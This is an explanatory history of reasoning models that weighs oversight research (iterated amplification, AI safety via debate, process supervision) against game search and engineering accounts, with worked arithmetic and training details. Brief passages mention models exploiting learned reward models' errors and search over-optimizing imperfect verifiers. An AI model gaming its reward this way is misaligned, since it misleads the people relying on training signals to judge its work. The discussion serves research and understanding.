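# Where Reasoning Models Came From: The Competing Claims of Oversight Research, Game Search and Engineering

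## What reasoning models are and what it means to claim credit for them

A reasoning model is a large language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it answers. The first widely used one was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. Researchers call the computation that a trained model uses to answer a question "test-time compute". Before o1, the dependable way to get better answers had been to train a bigger model on more text. Nathan Lambert recounts in *The Rise of Reasoning Models* that by 2026 the technique was standard and developers had moved on to building it into agents that use tools over long tasks.

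Three groups have a claim to the idea of reasoning models. The first worked on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. The second built programs that play poker and Go by searching through possible moves. The third, a group of engineers, found that sampling a language model many times and choosing among the answers works better than asking it once. Each group can cite dated work, but they are often claiming credit for different parts of a reasoning model, so it helps to identify those parts first.

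### One arithmetic problem, answered several ways

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and it can produce a different answer to the same question on each run.

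Denny Zhou (2025), in *LLM Reasoning*, a Stanford lecture, showed how much this choice can matter. In his example, a child has 3 apples, the father has 2 more than the child, and the model must work out how many they have together. Greedy decoding gave 5. Some less probable openings led to text that first worked out that the father has 5 apples, then added 3 to get the correct answer, 8. Those written steps are a chain of thought. The model also put much higher probability on its final answer when steps came before it.

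Writing before answering helps because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so an immediate answer gets very little of it. Zhou cites a 2024 theorem that makes this precise. A transformer (the network design behind these models) of constant size can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve, provided it writes on the order of T intermediate tokens. If it answers directly, it needs enormous depth or fails altogether.

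Some researchers object to calling this "reasoning". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that the extra tokens raise accuracy, but they argue against treating the text as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. They point out that the usual training rewards the final answer and does not guarantee that the steps are valid.

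Now suppose a program samples the apple problem five times (the samples are invented):

| Sample | Working | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | 5 |
| 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Dad has 3 + 2 = 5, and 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Dad has 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Dad has 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. Here that is 5, so the vote fails. It does better when many different workings lead to the right answer and the mistakes scatter. The justification is that the single most probable text need not end in the most probable answer. What one wants is the answer *a* with the largest total probability over all workings *r* for the question *x*:

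$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_r P(r, a \mid x)$$

Counting votes estimates that sum, and nothing in the procedure has to know what a correct solution looks like.

Best-of-N does need such knowledge. It relies on a verifier, a model or program that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the rule as follows, where *V* is the verifier's score for a candidate solution *y* to question *x*:

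$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} V(x, y_i)$$

An accurate verifier returns sample 3, even though the other four samples are wrong. Lambert gives the usual measure of how much a perfect selector could gain. If *n* samples contain *c* right ones, the chance that a random *k* of them include at least one right answer is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the table, that comes to 20% with one sample, 60% with three and 100% with all five. The improvement is only potential until there is a way to identify the good sample.

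A learned verifier needs marked examples to train on. Outcome supervision marks only the final answer, while process supervision marks every step. The solution "Together we have 3 + 2 = 5. Dad's other 3 make 8" reaches the right answer by luck, so outcome supervision gives it full marks, but process supervision marks the first step wrong. If a solution correctly gives the father 5 but then adds 3 + 5 to get 9, outcome supervision rejects the whole solution, while process supervision marks only the addition wrong. A verifier that learns to score steps is called a process reward model, or PRM. Scoring unfinished solutions also makes tree search possible, in which a program proposes a few next steps, scores them, drops the weak branches and continues from the rest.

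In all of this the model itself stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes it. The model makes attempts, a check assigns each a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded attempts become more probable. If an automatic check supplies the reward (does the final answer equal 8?), the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, scored each attempt against the others on the same question:

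$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In the table, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.4, so sample 3 gets +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. Training pushes the model towards writing like sample 3 and, more weakly, away from writing like the others. Zhou describes a simpler, related method in which the model repeatedly learns to imitate only the correct attempts. This is a form of expert iteration, which alternates between finding better answers than the model gives unaided and training the model on them.

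### Three ideas that come apart

The first idea is that more computation at answer time improves accuracy. Charlie Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, calls it one of the oldest ideas in AI and cites the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. In his own experiments with language models, he compared a small model given extra computation at answer time with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The small model generally did better on easier questions, or when it would have few questions to answer relative to the amount of its training. But on hard questions, or when there would be many to answer, the larger model was the better use of the same computation.

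Something also has to choose among the attempts or reward them, and much of the difficulty lies in this second idea. When Snell used a PRM to steer a search, results on the easiest problems showed signs of over-optimization as the search grew. Searching more against an imperfect score can turn up answers that score high but are wrong. On training, Zhou says that a reliable verifier matters more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm.

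The third idea is that training can teach a model to reason at length by itself, without a search program or verifier when it answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct final answers and a required format, without first showing it human-written solutions. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer. Majority voting raised the accuracy further to 86.7%, which shows that the first idea can still improve results after this kind of training.

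Kambhampati and colleagues divide the field into test-time scaling and post-training, which they call "largely orthogonal". They say post-training takes the checking a system would otherwise do when it answers and compiles it into the model's parameters. But both approaches use a checker, and different people built the checkers, the voting schemes and the training loops, so it makes sense to credit the checkers separately.

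A group can then deserve credit for one idea and little for another. Majority voting uses the first idea without a verifier. A Go program can search very well and contribute nothing on how to mark a written argument. Writers can also cite the same paper for different ideas. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites OpenAI's 2021 paper on training verifiers for its verifier, while Zhou cites it as an example of training on human-written solutions, which he thinks generalizes poorly.

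### The three accounts

According to the oversight account, people who wanted to supervise AI developed methods for judging reasoning, and those methods contributed to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, from 2023, found that process supervision beat outcome supervision even when models were judged by their final answers. It also presented the method as having advantages for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a broader claim in *What just happened?* He argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities, and he means it as an accusation. His detailed cases are chatbots and the scaling of language models. He mentions reasoning models only in a hypothetical, so his essay supports the broader claim much better than it supports the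 claim about reasoning models.

Noam Brown, who built champion poker programs before leading research on reasoning at OpenAI, represents the game-search account. He said in March 2025 that certain forms of reasoning model could have arrived 20 years earlier had researchers known the right approach, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived* (2025). The slides of his guest lecture for Stanford CS224R (2026) cover poker, then Go, then language models. According to Shurui Liu's notes in *Guest Lecture*, planning at the moment of decision produced large gains in all three.

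Zhou, who works at Google DeepMind, is the best spokesman for the engineering account. He argues that pretrained models could already reason, and that progress came from getting them to produce their reasoning steps, pooling many answers, and then training on the outputs that passed an automatic check. He contrasts this directly with the game tradition, saying that reasoning emerges from generating one token after another, without the exhaustive search of classic AI. He and Brown can both be right that extra computation helps and still disagree about whether search in games taught anyone how to use it in reasoning models.

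### Four questions and three tests

"Who deserves the credit?" runs together at least four questions.

Who had the idea first is the easiest question to answer and probably the least informative. If the idea is test-time compute in general, chess programs used it decades ago. Lambert notes that researchers had explored the key ideas behind RLVR before those ideas worked at scale in o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

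*Whose work did the builders use?* This question is about contribution, and documents and code can settle it. A contribution can be real but replaceable if someone else was about to produce the same work.

*What would have come later without it?* This question is about counterfactual credit, and people disagree widely on the answer. Brown's figure of 20 years suggests that a missing idea held the field back. Lambert reports that several sources think this kind of training became viable only with models from about 2024 onwards, because earlier ones were too weak. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the first results that gave his team confidence to mid-2023, so OpenAI may have had strong enough models somewhat sooner. He also regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the path of scaling up computers. If progress depended on stronger underlying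 models, then no group's early ideas sped it up by much, however good they were. Brown's claim covers only "certain forms" of reasoning model, so both views could be right. Ngo adds a warning that applies to every answer here: the past could have gone in so many ways that people easily settle on the version that flatters their own work.

People described the same work in different ways. OpenAI's 2023 page on process supervision ties the method to building aligned AI. In a July talk on the same research, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Hunter Lightman (2023) presented it as a way to better reasoning and more reliable models. Both descriptions are fair. The Berkeley course CS288 (2026) lists two advantages of chain of thought: the extra tokens give the model more computation, and the text, if it is faithful, helps people verify the answer. When a technique serves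 both purposes, its label is weak evidence about why anyone built it, and weaker evidence about whether it would have existed under another name.

Three tests help with the middle two questions. The first, documented use, requires a paper, code or a first-hand statement showing that the builders of a reasoning model used a given method, and resemblance is not enough. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces o1 as a merger of language models with "AlphaGo-style" reinforcement learning, which is an investor's description of the product. The guest list is better evidence because it shows that a poker researcher and a process-supervision researcher worked on the same project, but it doesn't show which of their methods went into the model.

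If separate teams independently reach the same method within months of each other, removing one of them would probably delay the method by only months. DeepSeek and the Kimi 1.5 team, both Chinese, published on the same day, January 20, 2025, but they were not fully independent, because o1 had been public for four months and everybody knew that such a model could be built. Their agreement is good evidence of how hard the method was to find once people were looking, but much weaker evidence of how long they would have taken to start looking without o1.

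The last test is whether a method survived when others rebuilt the result. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using no learned reward models, either outcome or process, for its reasoning tasks, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit the reward models' errors. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland took R1 as a sign that the answer might be plain "guess & check", with no need for process reward models or tree search. This is strong evidence against the claim that either was necessary. It is weaker evidence about history, because a method can lead researchers to a result and then become unnecessary once they know what to aim for.

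## Search in games and early proposals for overseeing AI, 2016–2021

The game-search account of reasoning models usually starts with Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Go has far too many possible continuations for a program to check them all, so it has to pick out the moves worth examining and judge positions without playing them out to the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to do both.

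### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used two neural networks. The policy network assigned a probability to each possible move. DeepMind first trained it to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win from a given position and was trained on games that the policy network played against itself.

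AlphaGo combined the two networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play from the current position and returns more often to the moves that have done well so far. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the value network helped judge positions partway through a game. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

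Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, simplified the design in 2017. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used one network for both jobs, saw no human games and started from random play. It ran 1,600 simulations before each training move, and each simulation went like this:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves already in the tree, always taking the one with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times simulations have tried it.
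2. On reaching a new position, run the network once to get move probabilities and an estimate of who will win.
3. Carry that estimate back along the path, updating Q and N for each move.

The bonus sends early simulations towards moves that the network rates highly. A move's bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate, so it has to keep leading to good positions to be visited more. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move based on how often it visited each one.

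These visit counts usually pick better moves than the network's own probabilities do, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate them. If π is the search's distribution over moves, p the network's distribution, v the network's estimate of the result and z the actual result (+1 or −1), then training minimizes

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term improves the network's evaluation of positions, and the second brings its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. The last term discourages large parameters. A better network makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats. After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

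DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it with and without search, allowing each program five seconds per move. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
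| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 rating points, which at face value means odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that the searching program would beat the network alone. But the network also depended heavily on search, because it had learned from 29 million games played by a searching program. The comparison also doesn't show how well a much bigger network would play without search.

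### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently found the same training loop and called it expert iteration. A fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate a slow tree search, the "expert", and then guides the expert's next searches. They applied it to Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

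In one of their comparisons, guidance from the trained network helped far more than extra computation. Adding the network to a plain tree search produced a program that won 97% of its games against the plain version, while doubling the number of simulations in the plain search produced a win rate of only 56%. Their final program also beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and in 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

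Anthony and colleagues published their first version after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it came out. They estimate that DeepMind used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did. Two teams with such different resources reached the same method within months, so neither made much difference to whether the loop was discovered. DeepMind's demonstration of how much the loop could achieve would have been harder to replace.

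### Poker, and how much search is worth

Poker programs took longer to adopt search, partly because the players' cards are hidden. The right bet depends on what the opponent might hold and on what the opponent thinks the program might hold. For years, researchers computed a strategy in advance for a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical, and their programs looked up each move during play. Noam Brown's slides for Stanford CS224R describe the annual computer poker competition as a contest in scaling up these precomputed strategies. The rules encouraged this by allowing unlimited computation beforehand but only two processor cores and a few seconds per hand during play.

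In 2015 Brown's group at Carnegie Mellon University entered such a program, Claudico, in an 80,000-hand match against four professionals. It lost 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). *DeepStack*, a paper on another group's program, reports that an opponent who exploited the weaknesses of four competition programs of this kind could win more than 3 big blinds per hand from each, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

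Libratus, the successor to Claudico, still began with a precomputed strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. When a hand reached its later stages, the program built a more detailed version of the remaining game and solved it during play, taking into account the blueprint for the rest of the game. Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017.

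Brown has since said that search did as much for poker as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. The scaling plot in his Stanford slides comes from a medium-sized poker game that he and Sandholm studied in 2017, a smaller test than the matches against professionals. Making the "model" larger here means having a precomputed strategy distinguish more situations, not adding parameters to a neural network. The estimate is also rough, since its range spans a factor of 100, and it doesn't provide a forecast for language models.

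Still, the history supports Brown's broader point that a field can neglect test-time compute for years while it scales up something else. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview from before he joined OpenAI, he drew the parallel with language models, saying that researchers were putting their effort into training and model size while the compute used to produce an answer stayed fixed. But poker programs would probably have adopted search without him, since DeepStack also replaced the stored strategy with reasoning during play at about the same time as Libratus.

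Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange rate directly. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models (AlphaZero is the general version of AlphaGo Zero) on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. All of them searched 64 positions per move in training. On the largest board he then varied the search from 1 position to 512 at test time, and compared models that had received different amounts of training. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program could do with about 15 times less computation at test time and play equally well. In other words, along a line of equal strength,

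$$C_{\text{train}}^{1.18} \times C_{\text{test}} \approx \text{constant}$$

where 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. If the network stays the same size, a program that searches 150 positions per move is about as strong as one with ten times the training that searches 10. The trade stops when the search is down to a single position, and for any given model the benefit of more search eventually levels off.

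Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute, and he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He explained that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might come up. But the search has to be repeated for every move, and training is done only once. He also warned that his results might be this smooth only in Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, which is some evidence that the smoothness isn't limited to Hex, but it doesn't test the exchange rate between training and test-time compute in another game.

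### Iterated amplification

Go and Hex have rules that determine who won. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method for tasks where no such rules exist and even an expert couldn't judge the result directly. One of their examples is comparing two designs for a city's transit system.

A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, has copies of the AI answer them, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do somewhat better than the AI alone, so the AI learns to predict their combined answer. Its copies can then help with slightly harder questions. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves human time.

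Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles. One gives the AI a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and asks where item x ends up after k applications. A simple decomposition halves the problem:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

The AI learns two or three applications first because they need only lookups. Its copies can then supply the halves needed for four to seven applications, and the process repeats for larger numbers. Across the five puzzles, the AI learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to decompose a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program played the part of the person throughout, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it remains open whether people can decompose messy real questions.

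They call the method "very similar to Expert Iteration". The main difference is that no outside measure of success guides it. Christiano had already made the connection in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he posted the day after DeepMind announced the program on October 18, 2017, in Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). In his comparison, the Go network is a weak decision-maker, tree search amplifies it, and training teaches the network to reach the amplified decision directly. He suggested that outside Go, one could amplify a system by having it break questions into pieces, or update a workspace many times in order to "think longer".

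Training a model to internalize what it achieves by thinking longer closely resembles how later reasoning models work, but the resemblance doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI used Christiano's post to build o1. The post is better evidence that oversight theory drew on game search. Christiano called AlphaGo Zero a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy, which implies that he already had the strategy. He took from Go a working example of the training loop and a reason to think it could be stable.

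Christiano also recognized a limit to the comparison with AlphaGo Zero. Tree search in pursuit of a simple goal would not preserve a system's good intentions in the real world, so he wanted a form of amplification that would. A commenter pointed out that every game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this respect and said the worry had partly motivated the 2018 experiments. AlexMennen (2018) argued in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating what it can do from what it is trying to do. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence that amplification would keep an AI's aims intact.

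Oversight research also influenced game research. Jones cites Christiano's post when he calls AlphaZero's training an "amplification process", and he thanks Christiano and Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, for advice. Jared Kaplan suggested the test of training against search. Survival & Flourishing, which also funds work on AI safety, funded the research. Jones's work is the clearest measurement of what search is worth in games, but it is hard to credit to game research alone.

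### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) borrowed from games more openly. Two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most useful true information. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose, not every consideration. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

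A result from complexity theory explains the appeal of debate. In it, the human judge is replaced by a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Such a program can settle problems in the class NP by only checking a proposed answer, but by judging a debate between perfect players it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which most theorists believe is much larger than NP.

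For example, in a debate about how many primes there are below some huge number, Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The original theory allowed the honest debater unrealistic amounts of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later removed the need for this under a new set of debate rules.

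Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. In their own experiment, a neural network had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, which they chose using a game-search method, Monte Carlo tree search. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, or 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance.

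Both proposals use extra computation mainly to produce a better training signal. Amplification discards the tree of subquestions after training, and a trained debater can give its opening answer without debating, although Irving and colleagues mention that it could simulate a debate first to strengthen that answer. The proposals therefore did little to establish that a model should think longer when it answers, and contributed more on how to judge an answer. Irving and colleagues noted that debate gives feedback on the whole game while amplification gives it at each step, a difference that resembles the later choice between outcome and process supervision.

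### GPT-f

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) applied methods from game search to a language model. Their system, GPT-f, wrote proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which a short program can check every step. Polu and Sutskever compared proving theorems to playing Go because both offer an automatic test of success and an endless supply of new practice material.

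To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the model might propose going through 4 + 1. That leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is just the definition of 5. For each open goal GPT-f sampled 32 possible steps, threw out the invalid ones and added any new goals to its tree. At first it worked on whichever goals the model had reached with the most confidence. Polu and Sutskever then trained the same model to predict whether a goal would turn out to be provable. The value of a set of goals was the product of these probabilities, because a proof needs all of them:

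$$V(g) = \prod_{g' \in \text{siblings}(g)} f_P(g')$$

They ran the prover, added the proofs it found to the training data, labelled each goal as proved or unproved to train a value function, and retrained, a process they likened to expert iteration. Two rounds raised the share of validation theorems proved from 42.56% to 47.21%. When they added the new proofs but left out the value function, the share reached only 43.15%. With a larger search budget, the final model proved 42.9% of the theorems in two attempts and 56.5% in 32. On a separate test set it proved 56.22%, against 21.16% for the previous best system.

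GPT-f passes the test of documented use, at least for the step from games to language models. Sutskever was also an author of the 2016 AlphaGo paper, and the GPT-f paper's acknowledgments credit Jakub Pachocki, later OpenAI's chief scientist, as one of the people who inspired its ideas. Polu and Sutskever presented the work as a way to study reasoning and gave no oversight rationale for it. The results also give some support to the engineering account, because pretraining on web and mathematical text raised the score of a model of the same size from 31.58% to 42.56%, more than twice the improvement from the two rounds with a value function.

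### What did not transfer

Metamath is a convenient place to try tree search because it shares much of what makes Go searchable, whereas ordinary language does not. A Go player has at most 362 options, counting a pass, so a program can list them all and keep a visit count for each. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens. GPT-f sampled 32 candidates instead of listing them all, but sampling can miss a good step if the model assigns it a low probability. In ordinary prose, sampling can also produce the same step in several wordings, which splits the visits among duplicates. The size of this space caused problems for later attempts to use tree search in general language models.

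Written reasoning also lacks exact rules. A Go program has rules that determine which moves are legal and how each one changes the board, and the Metamath checker has equivalent rules for the steps of a proof. No comparable program can confirm that "so the father has 5 apples" follows from the previous sentence in a worked solution. A search through written reasoning can therefore continue along a branch for many steps after a mistake.

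A game of Go ends with a winner, so every game AlphaGo Zero played automatically produced a correct label for its value network. A mathematics problem with a known answer can provide a similar label during training, but when a user asks a new question, nobody has the answer to compare against. A policy recommendation may have no answer key at all. Amplification and debate were attempts to do without one, but their 2018 experiments used algorithmic puzzles and image pixels. Anyone who wanted to choose among a language model's written solutions to new problems still had to build a system that could distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

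## OpenAI's early experiments and the first trained verifier for mathematics, 2020–2021

OpenAI's researchers say they were already experimenting with test-time compute in language models around 2020, the year of GPT-f. Most accounts of this period come from interviews they gave years later, after o1 had made the idea look obvious. The best document from the time is a 2021 paper on training a model to check solutions to school arithmetic problems.

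### What the researchers remember

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives the most direct account in a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He recalls looking at GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model they had just trained, with Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others in 2020. The next steps seemed fairly obvious to them: they would scale up pretraining and add other kinds of input, such as images, and they were "beginning to make experiments with test time compute". But he says OpenAI really started developing the idea of reasoning in 2021, "after the Anthropic people left", referring to Amodei and the other OpenAI staff who founded that rival company.

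Amodei co-wrote the amplification and debate proposals, OpenAI's best-known proposals for oversight. If McGrew has the dates right, OpenAI's main push on reasoning began after Amodei left. This is only modest evidence against the oversight account, because the proposals could still have influenced the people who stayed, and the first experiments came before the split.

McGrew himself wanted models to reason because GPT-3 didn't really have a scratch pad, a reason unrelated to supervision. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but only with a scratch pad. GPT-3 couldn't easily learn to use one from existing text, because people mostly publish finished work and keep the thinking in their heads, so the model would have to work out for itself how to think.

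The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2023 that Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, the plan was to give a language model more time and computation for each answer, in the hope of new academic discoveries. The name resembles AlphaGo Zero, and Sutskever had worked on both AlphaGo and GPT-f. But the name is poor evidence of where the method came from, because it is only a codename, and Latent Space's interview with Noam Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, treats it as an unconfirmed rumor.

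Brown does support the substance of the story. He recalls a meal with Sutskever in late 2021, when Brown still worked at Meta. Sutskever asked when he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Brown said it was quite far off because language models had no general way to reason. He thought scaling them up would become unaffordable before it solved this problem, and he expected a method that did solve it to take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed that something was missing but thought "maybe it's not that hard".

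Brown now says he was wrong about how long it would take. He didn't know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem with reinforcement learning. He says their early work had some success and, although it didn't produce a reasoning model, later work built on it. So OpenAI didn't need Brown to bring it the idea from poker. His experience with games had convinced him that thinking before acting helped a great deal, but also left him more pessimistic than Sutskever about doing it with language.

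Brown adds that many of the OpenAI researchers who looked at reasoning and reinforcement learning wanted models that learned more from less data, rather than a way to scale test-time compute. They expected to run out of training text before they ran out of computers. Łukasz Kaiser, another OpenAI researcher, still explains reasoning models this way in OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), a talk about his research.

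Kaiser also traces reasoning models to a measurement. Some time between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, he and his colleagues tested models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models reached about 35%, and the trend suggested that reaching 60% would take hundreds of trillions of parameters, for which there wasn't enough text on the internet. They therefore looked for a way to make models more powerful without simply adding layers, and "that's how we got to Reasoning Models". Kaiser co-wrote the paper that introduced GSM8K, so this part of his story can be checked against something written at the time.

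### A test that GPT-3 failed

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Paid writers composed the problems and explained the solutions in ordinary language. Other workers then solved the problems again, and the researchers fixed or removed any that produced different answers. In a final check of a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

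One of the three examples at the front of the paper contains a mistake. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Three of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so 14 of the 36 sodas are left. The printed solution includes an extra 3, which makes the total 25 and the answer 11. A program that marks solutions by comparing their final answers with 11 would reject a correct solution.

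Cobbe and colleagues first tried fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, here the 7,500 problems and their solutions. Larger versions of GPT-3 did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. They called the extrapolation naive, but cited this kind of evidence as their reason for seeking methods that scale better. This supports Kaiser's recollection, at least on why the team wanted an alternative to size.

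The same experiments showed how much it helps a model to write out its working. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out a solution before its answer, and 5.2% when the researchers trained it to give the answer alone.

### Training the verifier

The problem with writing out a solution one token at a time, Cobbe and colleagues argued, is that the model has no way to go back and correct itself, so one early slip can ruin everything that follows. Their remedy was to let the model start again many times and train a second model to pick the best attempt. They built it as follows:

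1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the training problems. This is the generator.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem. Label a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one, and incorrect otherwise.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels.

To answer a new problem, the system uses best-of-N with N = 100.

Step 2 produces about 750,000 labelled solutions. Nobody has to read them to label them, because every training problem already comes with a correct answer. Like all outcome supervision, this method also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

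The generator went through the training problems only twice. With more passes, its accuracy on a single guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell sharply as it became overconfident and its solutions grew too alike. Best-of-N depends on usefully different solutions, so training a model for it is somewhat different from training one to give a single good answer.

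The verifier is itself a language model. It starts as a copy of the generator, with a small addition that outputs a probability that the solution is correct. It makes this prediction after every token of the solution. If *v*ₜ is its prediction after token *t*, and *y* is 1 for a solution with the right final answer and 0 for any other, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{verifier}} \propto \sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_t - y)^2$$

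together with the ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for predicting the text of human-written solutions. The researchers simply added the two losses. Keeping the second one improved the verifier, probably because a model that understands the language of solutions is better placed to judge them.

AlphaGo Zero's loss contains the same squared error. Both programs learn to judge an unfinished attempt from how finished attempts turned out. Although the verifier scores every token, its training is still outcome supervision because the labels don't show which step went wrong.

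Scoring every token still helped. Cobbe and colleagues compared this verifier with one that gave a single score at the end. The single-score version learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, doing well on the training problems without getting better at new ones. The token-by-token version learned more slowly but eventually performed better. The researchers suggested that predicting throughout a solution encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning rather than memorize the answers. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, nearly eliminated the difference between the two versions.

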